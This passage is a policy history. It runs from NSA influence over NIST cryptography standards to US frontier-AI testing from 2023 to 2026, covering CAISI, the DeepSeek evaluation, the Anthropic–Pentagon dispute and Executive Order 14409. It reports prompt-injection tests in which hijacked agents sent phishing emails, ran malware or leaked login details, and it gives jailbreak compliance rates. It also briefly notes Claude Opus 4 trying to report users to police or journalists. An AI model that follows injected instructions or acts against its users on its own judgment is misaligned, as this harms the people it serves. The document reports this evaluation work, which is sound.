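The same suspicion fell on a set of elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000 for digital signatures. The NSA had supplied a "seed" number for each curve without saying where it came from. A hash function, which scrambles a number in a way that is hard to reverse, turned each seed into part of the curve's formula. This prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly. But if the agency secretly knew of a weakness that affected one curve in a billion, it could have kept trying seeds until it found such a curve.

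The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds by hashing joke sentences such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He died in 2023, and nobody could find the sentences. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that no serious person would worry about the seeds once someone found a readable phrase behind them. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a prize for finding the sentences.

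In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own version of the program and dated the seeds to 1997 and 1998. Those two years contain about 63 million seconds, so the NSA would have had much less room to search for a rare weak curve than with freely chosen seeds. The program yields about twice as many valid seeds as the published list contains, so one selection rule remains unexplained. This gap is small, and a backdoor now looks very unlikely.

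According to Anthropic, most researchers had already trusted the curves. Doubts still lasted for a quarter of a century, though no one found a flaw. They were understandable because, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out, the NSA did put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The NSA could have avoided much of the trouble by recording and publishing how it produced the curves in the 1990s, and NIST could have insisted on this before issuing the standard.

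### Authority without equal expertise

Congress had known that the Bureau was the weaker agency. Socolar (1987), in *The Computer Security Act of 1987*, testified that the Bureau would need much greater capability, while the Defense Department already had the staff and experience. He supported the bill anyway because he found the military's influence over civilian information "worrisome". Kammer told the House that the NSA had some technical skills the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Bureau's new duties to cost only $4 million to $5 million a year.

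The Bureau had the legal right to reject the NSA's advice, but it needed people who could find mistakes in that advice to use the right well. In July 2014 an outside panel that reviewed NIST's cryptography work after the Snowden disclosures similarly recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

A shortage of experts explains only part of NIST's failure. By August 2007, two outsiders had publicly explained what was wrong with Dual_EC_DRBG, so NIST no longer depended on the NSA or its own staff to identify the problem. It could have removed the method or required new points from a source that everyone could check. NIST seems to have trusted the NSA too much, and hiring more cryptographers might not have fixed that.

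NIST benefited from the NSA's expertise. The NSA knew how foreign intelligence services attacked computers, and the elliptic curves it supplied became some of the most widely used in the world. Ignoring that knowledge would have made civilian systems less safe. But the NSA also wanted to read other people's messages, so its advice could be meant to protect civilian systems or to make them easier to spy on, and NIST often could not tell which.

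## A civilian office becomes the government's AI tester, 2023 to 2025

NIST had been writing computer security standards for civilian agencies for decades when President Biden gave it a leading role in testing frontier AI models. Congress had also told it, in a law that took effect in January 2021, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NIST did not regulate AI companies, which probably made them more willing to show it their models.

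Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. He told NIST to create guidelines and benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and to work with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation on places to run the tests. The Energy Department had to develop tools for judging whether a model's answers could contribute to nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber threats. In November 2023 the administration founded the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of the technical work. Congress had not voted to create the institute, so a later administration could change it without a new law.

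The order also required companies to report to the government, as four senators described in a letter published in April 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters. Cloud companies had to report when foreign customers trained models of this size.

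The only compulsory part of the civilian testing system was the requirement that developers submit reports, which Biden based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Critics objected that he was stretching a defense law to regulate private companies in peacetime, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

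### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding giving it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could stop cooperating.

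Both companies continued the work, and in September 2025 they reported publicly that government testers had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. Elon Musk's company xAI had also signed a memorandum under Biden, and Google had promised to engage with governments, but Egan and colleagues could not tell how much either had shared.

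They also doubted that voluntary cooperation would last, because a developer that searches hard for problems can look worse than its competitors. Anthropic had drawn criticism after disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to show initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. In later tests, other companies' models behaved similarly. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on weapons assessments, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

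### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden set out a fuller division of labor on October 24, 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) called it a formal charter for the institute. It divided the testing as follows:

| Agency | Task | Deadline |
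|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that act on their own | Test at least two models within 180 days |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Build the ability to run classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks | 120 days |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Test for nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary | Build the ability within 120 days; finish first evaluations within 180 |
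| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks | 210 days |

The institute was the main point of contact between the government and AI developers. Other agencies had to send it their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency, including the NSA in its classified tests, found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the civilian institute would normally tell the developer and recommend what to do.

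The armed forces and intelligence agencies, not the institute, would judge whether a model was suitable for them to use. The institute's annual report on test results would go to the president through the national security adviser, so even the results of civilian testing would pass through the national security staff.

Biden's division of AI testing resembles the 1987 law on computer security, which gave NIST the unclassified systems and the NSA the classified ones. Under that law, an agency usually knew which kind of system it had, but Biden divided tests of the same model according to the secrets a tester needed. The institute, the NSA and the Energy Department could all receive a new model in the same month, and somebody would have to combine their results.

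On November 20, 2024, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce for this purpose. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop tests and run exercises in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. The subjects ranged from biology to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

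The institute chaired the task force, whereas a defense official had chaired the 1984 working committee on computer security. But the institute had no obvious way to make the NSA share a result the agency wanted to keep secret.

Very little of this bound the companies. Biden ordered agencies to build testing programs but left developers free to refuse the tests, and the goal of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". The August agreements were unenforceable, and TRAINS organized only the government's work. The 2023 reporting requirement had legal force, but it required companies only to give officials information about a model, not to submit the model for government testing.

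Another weakness was that every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on January 20, 2025, so his successor would decide how seriously agencies took them.

### What changed in 2025

Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The institute survived, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept giving it early access to their models.

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The Department of Commerce gave the office six tasks:

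- Develop guidelines for AI security and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks.
- Assess American and adversary AI systems, the use of foreign systems, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.
- Work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on test methods and evaluations.
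- Represent American interests abroad, including against foreign regulation.

The change was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested. The office stayed in NIST, remained industry's main contact in government, and still relied on voluntary agreements and unclassified tests. Biden's memorandum had also centered on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

But Biden had also told the institute to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. The new list dropped these and gave much more attention to foreign models. Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which could narrow its work considerably. It is easier to demonstrate that a model writes working attack code today than that a future model might escape human control. Biden's memorandum had explicitly covered models that carry out malicious acts on their own or automate the development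 of other models that can.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 softened this a little by recommending that CAISI and two research agencies give priority to keeping AI systems under human control. According to the House Science Committee, the plan also made CAISI the lead evaluator of national security risks from frontier models, including the nuclear and radiological risks that Biden had assigned to the Energy Department. CAISI would still need the department's experts and secrets to evaluate those risks, so in practice its job may have been to coordinate the tests rather than run them. CAISI was becoming more of a national security body, though it remained in a civilian agency.

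CAISI's budget did not match its duties. Egan and colleagues estimate that it received between $10 million and $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, out of almost $1.1 billion for NIST. Britain planned to spend $88 million on its institute in fiscal year 2026. The best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget paid $164,000 a year, while OpenAI advertised a job on its evaluation team at $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares. NIST now risked lacking AI experts in its dealings with the companies, as it had lacked cryptographers in its dealings with the NSA. Egan and colleagues proposed raising CAISI's budget to $59.2 million.

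### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published a comparison of Chinese and American models that the Action Plan had called for. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. Keeping a benchmark private prevents developers from training their models on its answers, although it also means outsiders cannot repeat the test.

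The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on nearly every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which American model one chooses. NIST published these cyber scores for the same models in a later evaluation:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
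| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking exercises, and CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. DeepSeek V3.1 scored far below GPT-5 on Cybench but only about seven points below Opus 4.

CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents that used the models. In a simulated environment, it gave agents ordinary tasks and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents using frontier American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American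 models.

The report also covered price and politics. GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. These comparisons are useful to a company choosing a model, but they differ from tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

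Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's staff calling the results preliminary, acknowledging limitations in their methods, and declining to assert that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general". The Commerce Department was both promoting American industry and testing its products, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had done with reactors.

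The promotional purpose is a reason to check the numbers, but it probably does not explain them. The difference between 94 and 8 percent is too large to come from a slightly unfair choice of questions. NIST itself disclosed that GPT-5, an American model, had found the answers online in three Cybench attempts. This would have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score, even if it had tried each exercise only once, and its lead over DeepSeek was much larger.

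The results also soon became outdated and applied only to the models tested. In 2026 NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74 percent of the tasks in a standard software engineering test, close to the 81 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though it was still far behind in hacking. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. This showed, within a year of the 2025 report, that Chinese models were not inherently easy to hijack.

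### The rival designs in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted an overseer with legal powers but disagreed about where to put it. In an April 2024 letter, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed requiring developers of the largest models to get a license before releasing them. The license would depend only on safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A riskier model might get a license for release only to approved customers.

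The U.S. Senate letter listed four possible overseers. An interagency committee, like the one that reviews foreign investments, could draw on experts across the government. The Commerce Department already had NIST and the export control bureau. The Energy Department had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with Restricted Data. A new agency would suit risks that did not fit any existing agency. The senators did not suggest that the Defense Department or the NSA lead the oversight, although an interagency committee could have included them.

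In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose Commerce. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created a review office there, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, developers would have tested their models with a "take-home test", and the under secretary would have had 90 days to review their safeguards. The bill presumed approval unless the office had a reason to object. The AI Safety Institute would have stayed separate and given technical advice, which might have preserved its good relations with companies by leaving regulation to another office.

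In 2024, the House Science Committee approved a bill to give a center like the institute a basis in law. ControlAI, a campaign group, wanted to go much further and make the institute an independent regulator outside Commerce.

Other senators preferred the Energy Department. Supporters could point to the more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at its national laboratories, a figure given in the text of a 2024 bill, AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require the department to start an evaluation program within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

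The program would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would offer classified testing and arrange outside assessments where feasible, and it would have 360 days to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

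| Design | Overseer | What a developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| Practice in 2025 | CAISI | Nothing |
| Senators' framework, April 2024 | One of four options | A license |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | New office in Commerce | A review, with 90 days for the under secretary and a presumption of approval |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Energy Department | Participation in the testing program |

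Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was stricter than CAISI's arrangements but less strict than a license. It would not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release one that failed. The bill also set no deadline for finishing a test. If officials decided that a developer had not "participated" until testing was complete, a slow department could hold up a release without finding anything wrong.

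The sponsors' list of incidents to study went beyond weapons to include threats to civil liberties and jobs, models that deceive their operators, and loss of human control. They defined loss of control so broadly that a model breaking almost any rule set by its designers would count, which could make serious cases hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Nationalization would bring AI closer to the government ownership of 1946 than anything CAISI was doing.

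Putting the program in the Energy Department would have kept it in a civilian agency, but the program's classified tests would not have received the public scrutiny that the DeepSeek report did. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and as of mid-2026 Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no further action.

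## The fight over who tests AI models, January to August 2026

By the end of 2025 CAISI was the government's main tester of frontier models, but it had no legal power over developers and depended on their cooperation. In 2026 officials began to argue about whether it should keep that role. The year's first dispute was about how the military could use a model, but it brought Anthropic, one of the first two companies to sign a testing agreement with CAISI, into open conflict with the Department of War.

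### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, which is mostly undisputed. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not see how the department used Claude.

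In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, 2026, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not normally be considered essential to it.

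Amodei refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei on March 4 about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

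In his four-page memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company had become hostile in its dealings with the press. The technical claims were weak. The government did not dispute in court that Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before anyone uses it, and Michael did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden flaw.

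The government's argument then rested mainly on trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". This is a more reasonable worry. AI models become outdated within months, so a military that depends on one supplier needs to know the terms on which it will get the next version. But this is a reason to buy from another supplier, which the department was always free to do, and much weaker evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own product.

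### The two court cases

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on March 9. The case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They traced Hegseth's decision to Anthropic's refusal in their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases in wartime.

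The California court decided the other case on August 27, almost entirely in Anthropic's favor. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The court also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

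Supporters of the designation criticized the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

The administration seemed divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but on September 4 Michael said the designation was still in force, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

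On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts applied different statutes, so both statutory rulings can stand, but they disagreed about whether Hegseth had violated the Constitution. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

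The dispute matters for testing because the NSA is part of the Department of War. If the NSA became the main tester, Anthropic would have to show unreleased models to a department that it was suing and whose secretary had publicly accused the company of "betrayal". Other developers could wonder whether the department might use a bad test result against them in a contract negotiation.

### Claude Mythos Preview

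On April 7 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. The company said Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

Some outside evidence supported the claim. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed about 270 bugs in its Firefox browser that it had found with Mythos and other models. But Mozilla gave much of the credit to the software it had built around the models, and it had also found many serious flaws with an older version of Claude. A test of the model alone could therefore understate what a skilled user can do with it, whichever agency runs the test.

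Anthropic had briefed senior officials before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial companies, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Amodei met White House officials on April 17. The NSA and NASA began using Mythos at about the same time, according to news reports that the California court later cited, less than two months after Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

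OpenAI soon had a model with similar hacking skills, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company. Several officials began to consider reviewing models before release, which the administration had resisted. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that the White House cyber office was working on a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as speculation.

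### CAISI loses a director and deletes an announcement

In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post story summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

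The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns and gave no reason beyond a change of direction. In both accounts Burns was out within days, but only the anonymous sources explained why.

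A fair argument against appointing Burns was that he would have overseen tests of his former employer and its competitors. The same argument would rule out many of the people who know how to test frontier models, because most have worked for a company that builds them.

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements, all voluntary, now covered all the leading American developers.

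The announcement disappeared from the website within days. Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*, based largely on unnamed sources, says the White House asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* says CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but were given no reason. Neither account suggests that the agreements ended.

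### Commerce against the security agencies

The deletion was a sign of a larger argument. In May, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in The Washington Post, reported that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies more say in evaluating models. Their account of the plan relied on two anonymous sources, and one person described the contest between Commerce and national security aides as a "knife fight". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross proposed the plan and wanted an evaluation center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

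Each side's reasons are known mostly from secondhand accounts. According to The Next Web, security officials thought that intelligence agencies should evaluate, before release, any model able to attack computers. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models to intelligence agencies, and that foreign governments would see American safety testing as a weapon. A third group, aides close to the industry, opposed both plans because they thought any regulation would slow American companies.

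Commerce's warning about cooperation was plausible, but the evidence that spring was mixed. Anthropic gave security agencies access to Mythos while it was suing the Department of War, so a company may cooperate with them even when relations are very bad. But Anthropic chose to do this and could decide what to share, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how companies would have responded to a permanent testing center run by an intelligence office.

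The security officials' case was strongest on hacking, where the NSA has long experience. Uren thought the intelligence community should obviously help with testing but should not control it, because models might also help people make biological or chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's specialty. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, similarly wanted the agencies to see such models early but thought Commerce should have a role in AI policy too, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

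By late summer some officials still favored sending the testing through the NSA, according to Gold's sources. Others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. CAISI had about 30 employees, roughly a third as many as its British counterpart.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump planned to sign an order on May 21, at a ceremony with the heads of leading AI companies, but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. He said he worried that the order could weaken America's lead in AI. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly objected. Trump signed a revised version in private on June 2.

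The text in the Federal Register divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST) |
| Decide what makes a model a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War |
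| Design the voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Choose the "trusted partners" who get early access | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | The National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA |

Trump's order does not mention CAISI. It put the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, in charge of the main technical decision. Treasury helped to design the test, but neither it nor NIST, the civilian standards agency, had a guaranteed say in Rudd's determination, and NIST had no right of appeal. Vandenberg's compromise in 1946 had let a civilian commission decide and given the military a right to be heard and to appeal to the president.

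The order is unclear about how far Rudd's power extends beyond setting the threshold. One clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, without naming an agency. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, said the director makes the final determination. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, thought the director also decided when to share assessments with developers and researchers, though the text gives little support for that reading.

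#### How the review would work

A developer that took part would go through roughly these steps:

1. It would ask the government whether a model under development counted as covered, based on how well the model could hack.
2. If the model was covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.
3. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.
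4. The developer would release the model to the public when it wished.

The 30-day period is a maximum and runs before the release to partners, not the public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days if the partners needed time to repair their systems, but the order does not require a developer to wait at all.

Secrecy keeps developers from training on the benchmark's questions and hides from foreign governments which attacks worry American officials most. But a developer also cannot easily tell in advance whether its model will pass the threshold. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

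The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. That risk would exist wherever the government stored its findings. The Service also noted that Trump had relied on existing budgets, and that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

The clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" limits only what officials can do under the order. They can still act under other laws, as they did with Anthropic ten days later.

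#### The May draft

The draft that Trump rejected in May was very similar to the final order. BGR found two notable changes. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The draft had also named the director of NIST as a person to consult, and the final order added the Commerce Secretary above him. This gave Commerce's leadership a formal place in the consultations, but the draft had already included the department through NIST, and the department gained no power to decide anything.

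The Next Web described the May draft as giving CAISI a formal mandate and making companies report on their most powerful systems. That description is probably wrong, or refers to an earlier version, since BGR and CSIS compared the texts and found them largely the same.

The shorter review was a limited victory for Sacks and the companies. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR who used to advise Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order only to see Trump sign almost the same document. CSIS doubted that much would change, because the main developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. It also questioned why Treasury should run the clearinghouse when most of the government's cyber expertise was elsewhere, and attributed the choice to Bessent's unusually active role in dealing with the companies. The order did not mention Cairncross's proposed intelligence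 center, but it gave the security agencies most of what they could have wanted from one.

### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. Cairncross was reportedly one of those officials. The reason given was growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results inside the government. This account follows Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

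Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, did not address the complaint and said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI plans. Gold's sources described a wider restriction, under which CAISI could not communicate with the public or even attend meetings with other agencies. If they are right, this restriction is harder to justify than the pause in publication, because concern about public misuse does not explain keeping the government's own testers out of government meetings.

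Budd objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise and did not ask to reduce its role. He wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research where possible. His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, including its public evaluation of the V4 Pro model on May 1. He argued that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe products and help outside researchers design better tests.

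The pause probably deprived the public of more information about Chinese models than about American ones. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had never guaranteed publication, and CAISI's best-known reports compared Chinese models with American rivals. Those reports also had the weakest case for secrecy, because anyone could download and test the DeepSeek models. The pause was still in effect in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the office had stopped publishing its research.

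CAISI also lost its second director in three months when Fall resigned on July 20, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported and the Commerce Department confirmed. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick in a letter why the office still had no permanent head.

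### Commerce withdraws two models

The strongest action against a model that summer came from a civilian department. On June 12, Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed an export license before it could provide two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public that week. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone.

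*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the fullest account. According to Rasser, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that worked on the models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent, and Lutnick sent the letter after about 24 hours of hurried discussion. Rasser could not establish whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's finding, or whether Anthropic had a fair chance to answer it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and later called the action overblown.

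CAISI existed to answer this kind of question. It had an agreement with Anthropic and experience with jailbreaks, and it was part of Lutnick's own department. Nothing public shows that he asked it to test the claim first. He appears instead to have acted on a report from Amazon, which develops its own AI models. Even if Amazon was right, its report was a weak basis for closing a service worldwide without a published test.

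The legal basis was uncertain too. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a person who types a question into Claude never receives the model, which stays on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

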